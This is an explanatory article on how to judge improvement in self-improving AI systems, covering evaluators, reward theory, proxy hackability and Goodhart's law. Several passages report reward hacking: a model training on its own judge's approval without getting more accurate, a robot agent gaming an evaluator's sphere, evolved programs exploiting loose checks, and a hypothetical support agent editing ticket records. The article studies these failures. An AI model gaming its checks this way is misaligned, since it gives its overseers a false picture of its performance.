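# Defining good performance for self-improving AI: checks, long-term outcomes and user standards

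## What self-improvement means and why it needs a standard

A self-improving AI system is one that helps to produce a changed version of itself, which replaces the old version if some evaluation scores it as better. The idea predates any machine that could attempt it. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design more capable machines. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite raised its expected reward. The systems that exist in 2026 are less ambitious and more varied. The organisers of a workshop on the subject at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, pointed to language-model agents that rewrite their own code or prompts, and to robotics software that patches its controllers using live data.

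According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some leading companies apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any AI feedback on model building, while others apply it only to AI that builds models entirely without people. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. This counts as recursive self-improvement under the broader definition but not the stricter one.

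Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, offer something more exact. They write an agent at time t as a pair, (θ, Σ). Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and Σ for the harness: the instructions, memory, tools and control logic that turn a bare model into an agent. One step of self-improvement is then, in simplified form,

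(θ, Σ) at time t+1 = U(earlier versions, E)

where E is whatever the agent's own running has produced (transcripts, critiques, test results, proposed edits) and U is the rule that commits a lasting change. "Lasting" excludes a chatbot that adapts to what a user wrote three turns ago and loses it all when the conversation ends. But nothing in the formula requires the new version to be better than the old one. U could commit bad edits forever and still fit. The "improvement" in self-improvement has to come from somewhere else.

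### One turn of the loop

Most improvement loops repeat the same few moves: run the system, evaluate the result, propose a change, test it, keep it or throw it away. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, describes one in unusual detail. Coding agents tried to improve the software of a simulated kitchen robot, whose target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. No human wrote any robot code. Each round went roughly like this:

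1. The robot attempted its tasks. The fridge task took about fifteen steps, such as locating the shelf or grasping an object.
2. An evaluator with access to the simulator's internal state judged every step and returned a short diagnosis, for instance that the gripper never made contact.
3. A coding agent received the recorded failures, the diagnoses and camera images, and wrote a code change. Where no code change could fix the failure, it filed a request for a new external model, which another agent then found and installed.
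4. The change went through physical tests in simulation. It first had to fix the exact failure that prompted it. Then the old and new versions ran against each other on fresh scenes and on a task withheld from the coding agent.
5. Changes that passed went live in the next round.

Steps 4 and 5 make up the acceptance gate, which decides whether a proposed update replaces the current version.

The loop ran for 123 rounds over several weeks. Its changes kept passing their tests, but the fridge task never succeeded. The evaluator was part of the problem. It used a sphere to define "reached the object", and the agent's code came to park the robot exactly on the sphere's surface. Earlier, the evaluator had reported the wrong cause of failure when the condiments started out of view, so the agent kept re-ranking visible look-alikes. Wang corrected the diagnosis to report that no camera could see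 the target. The agent, still using the same underlying model, then requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it, and had a working search skill by round 16.

Wang stresses that this was one long experiment, not a controlled study. The evaluator was also not the only problem. Long tasks mostly fail at their first step, so almost all the accepted changes were to perception, and later skills got little practice. Still, people had to make about two repairs to the testing apparatus for every accepted skill change, which suggests that much of the effort in such a project goes into fixing the tests.

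### What changes, and who checks it

A loop can change other things besides a robot skill. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. Their classification is the most useful overview of the field so far.

The first axis is what the system improves. Some 393 papers concern improvement during deployment: the system revises an answer before handing it over, adjusts its weights for the query at hand, or edits its own harness. These differ mainly in how long they last, since a revised answer is gone when the task is over and an edited harness stays. Another 340 papers concern training, where the system generates data or rewards that update its weights. In 318 the object of improvement is the evaluator, and in 139 the system does AI research itself. One system in that last group ran the entire post-training of a 30-billion-parameter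 model, over several weeks and with no human in the loop, and came eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. (The remaining 60 papers are theory, limits and safety.)

The second axis is how far humans are out of the loop. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, the signal is automatic, such as a test suite or a learned score, but people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes. Nearly all the papers have a human on the loop. Every cell in the closed-loop row has few papers, and Chen, Wang and Qu consider the most consequential of these cells to be the one where a system rewrites its own definition of "better".

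The counts show little more than which areas researchers are working on. Keyword rules applied to titles and abstracts sorted most of the papers, and a single annotator made corrections. The counts include work inside companies only when the companies publish it.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls a loop "recursive" only if a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. Repeated edits to memory or skills under a fixed rule don't qualify. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) tests for this by requiring a successor to achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same resources. One fixed outer evaluator must do all the scoring. If the evaluator changes along with the system, as *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out, a higher score may reflect new criteria and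 no change in the system. Some designs change the evaluator on purpose. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and Lane, 2026), coding agents and the reviewers that grade them evolve together.

### Better by which evaluator?

Chen, Wang and Qu define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where an evaluator defines what counts as better. The evaluator can be a proof checker, a test suite, a person with a rating form, or another model. In early systems, the evaluator was often harder to see. EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own problem-solving rules, relied on its user as the evaluator, although it looked autonomous. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and pruned unproductive rules by hand.

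*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that the same training can be a success by one standard and a failure by another. A small language model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou also checked the answers for an exact match with the known solutions, but kept the results out of the training. Over the course of training, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy by exact match stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded exact matches instead and held everything else fixed, accuracy rose by about three points and the model's acceptance rate stayed flat.

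The experiment used a deliberately hard setting, with three repeats. Zhou had the model answer without written-out reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the model could reason first, the gap between the judge's scores and the truth shrank to between 9 and 13 points. The experiment shows that a judge's scores can differ from the truth, but it is a poor guide to how much they usually differ.

This case illustrates several terms that recur throughout the subject. The *true objective* is what the people responsible want, here correct answers. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for it, here the judge's approval. The *reward* is the number that training pushes upward, and in the first version of the experiment Zhou used the proxy as the reward. *Reward hacking* is raising the reward in a way that does nothing for the true objective, as happened here. It doesn't require intent,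 because training reinforces whatever scores well, and a convincing wrong answer scored well. There is also formal work on when a reward can be hacked.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 114 studies of self-improvement and distinguishes the development signal, which guides the loop's choices, from an audit, which assesses the result from outside those choices. In 24 of the studies, gains on the development signal carried over to an audit only partly or not at all, so the maths example is not an isolated case. But 24 out of 114 is not a failure rate. In six of the 24, the problem was in a comparison method or a discarded candidate, and most of the other studies did not pair the two kinds of score, so it is unknown whether their gains carried over. An AI model also did much of the coding of the papers, and human checks on a sample found it fairly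 error-prone.

### A ranking of signals

If every loop depends on its evaluator, some evaluators should support more improvement than others. Chen, Wang and Qu put them in four levels.

Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, are the most reliable checks. They cannot accept a false proof, so a self-improvement loop can run against one indefinitely without recording a false gain. Execution feedback, which means running a program and seeing whether it passes its tests, ranks second. It is reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges rank third. These are AI models that score work with no guarantee that the score is right, and their own competence limits how far the loop can improve. A model's intrinsic signals, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers, rank last. They take almost no effort to compute and are the easiest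 to game. The more reliable checks cover fewer tasks, since few tasks have a proof checker but nearly any output can be given a confidence score.

They claim that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this order, but they call it "a qualitative pattern we observe throughout the corpus, not a measured law", and the caution seems right. One study in their corpus bears directly on the bottom level. Models from three providers went through ten rounds of self-critique with no outside information, and the amount of new content per round fell by 55%, until a single verification step at round three raised it again. They also cite a coding system that counts against the pattern. Its success rate climbed and then collapsed, at times to near zero, while it trained on a perfectly checkable pass/fail reward, so a signal from high up the ranking is evidently not enough. They also suspect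 that researchers favour maths and code because checking takes little effort there, and a pattern drawn from published successes would partly reflect that preference.

The ranking also takes the objective as given, because it orders signals only by how faithfully they track progress toward a target. A loop could have a reliable evaluator and steady gains and still be working on a question that no longer matters. Chen, Wang and Qu call this failure "frame lock-in" and say that, unlike the other failures they describe, it can't be detected from inside the loop. The ranking also leaves out what happens months later and what the particular person who received the work thought of it, though ordinary organisations rely on both kinds of evidence.

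### Three families of standard

A standard is the rule or measure used to judge whether one version of a system is better than another. The standards in use fall into three families. *Numerical metrics and checks* apply a procedure to the work soon after the system produces it. Examples include unit tests, benchmark scores and an AI judge's marks. *Long-term outcomes* are later events that the work was meant to bring about, such as a patient's recovery or a customer's renewal. *User-relative standards* depend on whom the work is for, so the same answer can be good for one person and bad for another.

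The comparison below follows from how each kind of signal arises. It does not rest on measurements, and particular cases will break it.

| | Metrics and checks | Long-term outcomes | User-relative standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds for most software tests, hours for a simulated robot | Weeks to years | Minutes to days after use |
| Cost | High to build, low to run again | Cheap to record; the expense is in running each version long enough | Users' time and patience |
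| Noise | None for an exact check, considerable for an AI judge | High, since prices, seasons and rivals also move the result | High for any one user, who gives few verdicts |
| Coverage | Only what somebody thought to encode | Wide, including effects nobody listed, but with little hint of which action caused them | Needs and tastes that differ between people, for those who respond |
| Who supplies it | Engineers, domain experts, judge models | Records of what people later did | The users themselves |

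Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent that rewrites its own instructions and tools. The agent handles 2,000 conversations a week, each with a different customer, and the company records three things about each conversation: the result of a check that the ticket was resolved, the user's rating, and whether the customer is still a customer after 90 days. The first two arrive within days. The third takes almost 13 weeks, so if the agent adopts one update a week, 12 more versions will have gone live before an update's first retention figure arrives.

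Suppose one of these updates makes the agent give shorter answers and close tickets sooner. Its score on the resolution check rises because more tickets are closed. Customers with simple questions appreciate the speed, but those with complicated billing disputes feel dismissed, so the ratings split. Three months later, retention is down because the customers with billing disputes have left.

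## What a reward can express, and why proxies fail

### From an aim to a number

The invented company wants customers who stay because the agent solves their problems. To act on that goal, an improvement loop needs a number for each version. The most developed theory of such numbers comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward.

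The standard model there is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations an agent can be in), actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, so each version of the support agent counts as a policy. A run produces a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the *discounted return* adds them up:

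G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. A policy's value, J(π), is its average return over many runs, and a higher J means a better policy.

The choice of the discount factor γ changes the aim. Suppose one step is a week, and the system gets a reward of 1 if a customer is still there 13 weeks after a conversation. On the day of the conversation, that reward is worth about 0.25 with γ = 0.9 and about 0.88 with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9, the best policy would therefore lose a loyal customer to gain a reward of 0.3 today. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists discounting among the ways a reward goes wrong.

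Even simple aims take some work to encode. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes the reward behind the Go-playing systems of the 2010s: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. The developers also had to choose a rule set that a computer could score, because human rule sets for Go give different winners in rare cases.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a co-author of the field's main textbook, proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. This is the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from the classical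 theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the goal either ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third prospect doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

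These four guarantee a utility u for every whole history, and that already yields a reward of sorts: after each step, pay the change in utility. The trouble is that working out the payment may require a record of everything that has happened so far. Most of reinforcement learning uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t in front of two possible futures, and the difference in their worth must shrink by a factor γ(t) that depends on t alone. Utility then takes the form

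u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where h is the rest of the history. They prove that a Markov reward of this kind exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions. The result also covers a designer who observes more than the agent does, as the company does when it sees renewal records, provided that the designer computes the reward and sends it to the agent.

Real goals can fail these tests. A manager may be unable to rank a privacy breach against the loss of a hundred customers and may also refuse to call them equal, which violates completeness. A hard limit, such as a cap on average complaints, can violate independence and continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can only encode goals that make every pair of outcomes comparable and put all values on a common scale.

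Decades of psychology experiments have shown that people's choices also violate the classical conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behaviour is separate from the goals they would express, and that their theorem assumes goals somebody can express rationally. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but whoever has to write the goal down still faces the difficulty of expressing it rationally.

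### A goal that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a designer can express as a reward when the environment and its states are fixed. The designer could define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. The paper proved that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

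A small version of the problem has two states, A and B, and two actions, left and right. The agent keeps visiting both states whatever it does. The designer accepts only two policies, "always left" and "always right". Suppose some reward makes both optimal.

1. Because "always left" is optimal, left is a best action in A and a best action in B.
2. Because "always right" is optimal, right is also a best action in A and in B.
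3. Any policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal.
4. So "left in A, right in B" is optimal too, and so is the reverse.

No Markov reward on these states can express "be consistent". Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the agent must act differently in the two states, and the same reasoning applies. They also give the example of always moving in the same direction across a grid.

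A weaker requirement lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues show that this makes some additional tasks expressible. Consistency remains inexpressible when the agent's actions have no effect on which state comes next. In that case, a policy's value is the sum of a part earned in A and a part earned in B, so the values of the two consistent policies add up to the same total as those of the two mixed ones. The consistent policies therefore cannot both have higher values than both mixed ones.

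The support agent could run into this problem. Say it handles billing and technical tickets, and can address customers by first name or surname. The company accepts either, as long as the agent uses the same one on every ticket. A reward computed only from the current ticket and reply cannot express that preference. But if the state also includes how the agent addressed the previous customer, the company can give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the two consistent styles will earn the most reward.

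Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to temporal γ-indifference and point to later work by Abel's group that repairs it by enlarging the state in this way. But each yes-or-no fact in memory doubles the number of states, and memory doesn't help the manager who can't rank a privacy breach against lost customers. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) offers another repair, which is to make the reward several numbers instead of one. Such a reward can characterise any set of deterministic policies, though someone then has to decide how to combine the numbers.

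Abel and colleagues tested how often a task cannot be expressed as a reward. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. The share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks are a poor sample of what people want, so these fractions don't show how often real tasks are inexpressible. More practically, they also give an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It needs a complete model of the environment, which a company with live customers does not have. Abel and colleagues prove, too, that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. An agent whose products and refund rules change every few months may therefore need a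 new reward even if its aim has stayed the same.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Most designers never get as far as these limits, because they can't write down the true reward even where one exists. They write a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of when a proxy can mislead. Two reward functions with values J₁ and J₂ are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ such that

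J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, the two are *unhackable*, and a change that raises the proxy can never lower the true value.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value also depends on the numbers. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom (true worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

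The main theorem concerns policies that may act at random, such as one that cleans the attic on half of all days. Over the set of all such policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Any useful proxy is therefore hackable if it ranks policies differently from the true objective.

This is because a policy's value is linear in how often it visits each state and action. The value is the sum of the reward for each state and action multiplied by its visit count, with later visits discounted. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts. Each reward function then has one uphill direction, in which value rises fastest, and it is the same everywhere. If two reward functions have different uphill directions, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the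 other. Random policies fill the space densely enough that there is always a policy at the end of that step. In the cleaning robot example, the proxy that ignores the kitchen gives 0.5 to cleaning only the attic on half of all days and 0 to cleaning only the kitchen every day. Their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy is hackable once random policies are allowed, although it was safe for all-or-nothing policies.

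Looking only at good policies, or only at nearly deterministic ones, does not help, since those sets also contain small regions without gaps. With a finite set of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, unless all the policies behave alike. An acceptance gate that chooses between a handful of candidate versions has such a finite set. But the theorem guarantees only that some such proxy exists, and the company's resolution check may not be it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two policies, the proxy's own optimum and a reference policy, and proves a proxy unhackable relative to them.

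Skalse and colleagues rightly call their definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no dishwashing robot will find that policy. A hackable proxy is also not always hacked in practice. In an experiment they cite, researchers built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimisation led to hacking in five. The theorem is therefore best read as showing that nobody can certify an imperfect proxy as safe under unlimited optimisation. The remaining options are to restrict the policies, limit the optimisation, or validate the result by other means before deployment.

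The fix for reward hacking depends on where the fault lies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints. If the support agent's reward counts a ticket as resolved whenever the customer stops replying, the company has to change the reward. If the agent has found a tool that lets it edit ticket records, the company has to remove that access. The boundary between the two is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

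### Goodhart's law in four variants

Hackability means that a proxy can diverge from the aim it stands for. Economists had long used a looser term for this, Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

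In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. If the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, the versions with the highest M tend to have both high G and lucky noise. The support company tests twenty versions on a week of ratings and adopts the winner, and the winner's ratings fall the week after. If true quality and luck follow independent bell curves of equal width, a version that scores four points above average is on average only two points better. Every inexact measure has this effect, but it is the mildest form of Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, since Bayesian statistics can discount a high score by the right amount.

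*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system outside the range where the relationship between the proxy and the goal was observed. For example, trimming long replies raised satisfaction, so the loop keeps trimming until the agent sends one-line answers that leave out steps customers need. This is harder to foresee than a lucky score because data from the ordinary range may not show that the relationship fails outside it.

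In *causal* Goodhart, intervening on the proxy breaks its correlation with the goal. Suppose short conversations were correlated with happy customers because easy questions led to both. An update then makes the agent end conversations early, which leaves hard questions unanswered.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. For example, the company pays its support staff a bonus based on the agent's resolution rate, and the staff start filing trivial tickets for the agent to close.

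These mechanisms often occur together, but they need different remedies. Retesting a winner on fresh data corrects for luck but does not stop staff from filing fake tickets. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, where further optimisation is merely useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it does damage. The paper proves that the form depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often that gap is extremely large, and that long tails favour the strong form. Average agreement between a proxy and a goal is therefore weak evidence that the proxy is safe to optimise heavily, because the rare, large disagreements determine the result.

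### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of this assumes that the system takes its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In its example, a designer named Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, and it doesn't cover lava because none of those maps had any. On a new map with lava, a robot that maximises the written reward may drive straight through it.

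Inverse reward design treats what Alice wrote as an observation about what she wants. The assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour *in the environment they had in mind*. In symbols,

P(written reward w̃ | true reward w*) ∝ exp(β × expected true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

where β stands for how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this around into a probability for each candidate true reward. A reward that punishes lava severely would have led to the same behaviour on Alice's maps as one that ignores it, so her written reward is no evidence between the two. The robot samples several candidates, plans for the worst of them, and takes the long way round.

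The method requires the training environment, a model of how the agent turns a reward into behaviour, the rewards the designer could have written, and a space of possible true rewards with a prior probability for each. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise assumes that the written reward, the alternatives to it and the agent's planning method are known. The true reward must also be in the candidate space, or the inference cannot find it. The exact calculation is intractable for all but small problems, because it involves planning under every reward the designer could have written.

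In simulated tests on maps with 5% lava, robots that used this inference entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. The advantage was harder to get when the reward relied on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target, because it had to label lava as one of those three. A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. No human designers took part, so the tests did not show whether people's mistakes match the model's assumptions.

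The support company can apply this idea without the mathematics by recording which tickets the team was looking at when it wrote the reward. If those were all password resets, the reward provides little evidence about how to treat a customer who is closing a dead parent's account. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) takes the idea further by having designers write a separate reward for each environment, then combining the rewards as several observations of one aim. This method made the work easier for the designers and improved the results.

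### How people write rewards

In practice, people mostly write a reward, watch what happens and edit it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The well-known successes were designed this way too. As Mathewson recounts, Sony's developers first rewarded their Gran Turismo racing agent for progress around the track. It learned to follow fast opponents and collect the reward without risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking. OpenAI's developers gave their agent for the video game Dota a weighted sum of signals, with weights based on expert opinion and test results. When they tried rewarding only wins and losses, training took about ten times as long.

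Designers usually use *shaping*, which means adding rewards for intermediate progress, because the true measure is too sparse to learn from. To test how this affects the original aim, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants had an hour and chose four numbers: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

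With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to correct optimal behaviour. With them in opposite corners, only 47% did, so more than half failed to encode the task even in this small world. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Because the agent collects its reward at every step, its best policy is then to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the values seem to rank the situations sensibly.

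Most of the experts made this kind of judgement. When describing their approach, 83% said they weighed how good each situation was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate over time. Nearly all (97%) shaped their rewards, although the available algorithms could have learned from the plain measure. The split between adjacent and opposite corners also somewhat supports inverse reward design, since many of the rewards were right for the easy layouts and wrong for the hard ones.

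The other fault was overfitting, in which a reward suits one learning algorithm and fails with another. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy case, 15 had discarded a reward that did far better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 rewards with the same learning algorithm under different settings. Changing the discount factor or learning rate produced an almost unrelated ranking of the rewards, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical order.

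These results come from one toy domain, and the size of the effect may be quite different for a language-model agent. The direction still matters for self-improvement, because each accepted update can change how the system learns, so a reward that a team tuned by watching one version may work badly for the next. Unlike the support company, the participants had a formula for true performance, and Booth and colleagues could check their rewards against it.

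## Pass/fail checks and numerical scores

Some tasks have something close to a formula for true performance. We can test whether a program sorts a list, or check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in. Improvement loops use such checks in two main ways. They can train a model on the answers that pass, which changes its weights, or they can keep the weights fixed and use the model to search for programs that score well.

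### Training on answers that pass

Researchers call the training method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, count it among the main ways of improving how language models reason. One round usually goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths problem with a known result or a programming task with tests.
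2. It writes several answers, say eight, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. The check gives each answer 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. Training compares each answer with the average of its group. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the passes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The update makes the model more likely to write answers like the passes and less likely to write answers like the failures.
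5. The updated model goes on to the next problem.

A common version of step 4 compares each answer with the average of its group. If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, none of them differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them. This version therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

The check depends only on the end result, so nobody has to write a worked solution. The model can reach the answer by any method, including ones its developers would not approve of. Zhou's maths experiment used this kind of reward in the run where accuracy improved.

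### Searching for programs that score well

The best-known system of the search type is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) described in a white paper. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a numerical score. In each round, a language model rewrites parts of some of the better-scoring programs found so far. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best become starting points for later rounds.

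Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied the system to 67 maths problems. For most of them, they evolved programs that search for solutions instead of evolving the solutions directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. This saves calls to the language model, because one call produces a search program that can then try millions of candidates by itself. The method only works where scoring a candidate takes almost no time.

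According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system matched the best known solution on about 75% of an initial set of more than 50 open problems and beat it on 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It sped up one component of Gemini, the language model that powers AlphaEvolve, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve therefore helps to produce its own successor, but so far by shortening training rather than improving the model.

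A follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), lists uses in other fields. For example, an electricity-grid model now finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%, according to the company's own figures. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, which is some evidence that the method doesn't depend on one company's system.

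Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's search was good at finding constructions that were within reach of known mathematics but that nobody had had the time to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Human advice also helped. On one geometric problem, AlphaEvolve did much better once the prompt mentioned that a construction of a certain size was possible, even though both runs used the construction's size as the measure of progress.

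### What makes a domain checkable

A check can drive an improvement loop only if someone can define success precisely enough for a program to test it. Testing an answer must also take much less work than finding one, because the loop will run the test thousands of times. Finally, passing the test must mean that the work is good, a requirement most checks don't meet.

A search also needs a score that ranks near misses above hopeless attempts. One of the problems in Georgiev and colleagues' set asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than counting the touching cylinders. The count is the same whether two cylinders almost touch or are far apart, so it doesn't show when the search is close.

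They also ran into what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can only test that at a finite number of points, so a function that dips below zero between them still passes. In other cases the search settled on stable, trivial solutions, and they had to design the evaluator to steer the search away from them.

Google's guidance for AlphaEvolve users deals with part of this by splitting the evaluator into stages. In Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, a candidate program goes through validation, then verification, then evaluation. Validation checks whether the code can run and whether it should, which includes security and compliance reviews. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score such as −10,000 for any program that fails validation, so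 that good performance can't make up for the failure.

Estimates of the work involved differ widely. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours on average to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months finding the unstated constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. A likely explanation is that learning what an evaluator left out takes much longer than writing the first version.

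Parts of the job at the invented support company are checkable in this sense. A program can compare a refund with the order record and refund policy, or confirm that a customer logged in after a password reset. This kind of program can't check whether a reply to a billing complaint was dismissive.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs that people want for other purposes, while *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that revises its own code. The researchers started from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaced its required proof with a benchmark score, since in practice nobody can prove that a new tool or prompt will help an agent.

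The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before the fix. It passes if its change makes hidden tests succeed without breaking anything that worked before.

The system keeps an archive of every working agent it has produced. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy then attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. Only an agent that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to 140 further tasks. Testing in stages saves money and also deals with noise, since chance alone can easily move a score of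 40% on 60 tasks by six points in either direction.

After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout, and the gains came from changes to the harness, such as an editing tool that replaces a few lines instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model pick the best.

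In one comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress tapered off early. In another, the system kept only its latest version, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent's lineage includes two versions that scored lower than their parents, so a rule that discarded every drop in score would have ended that lineage.

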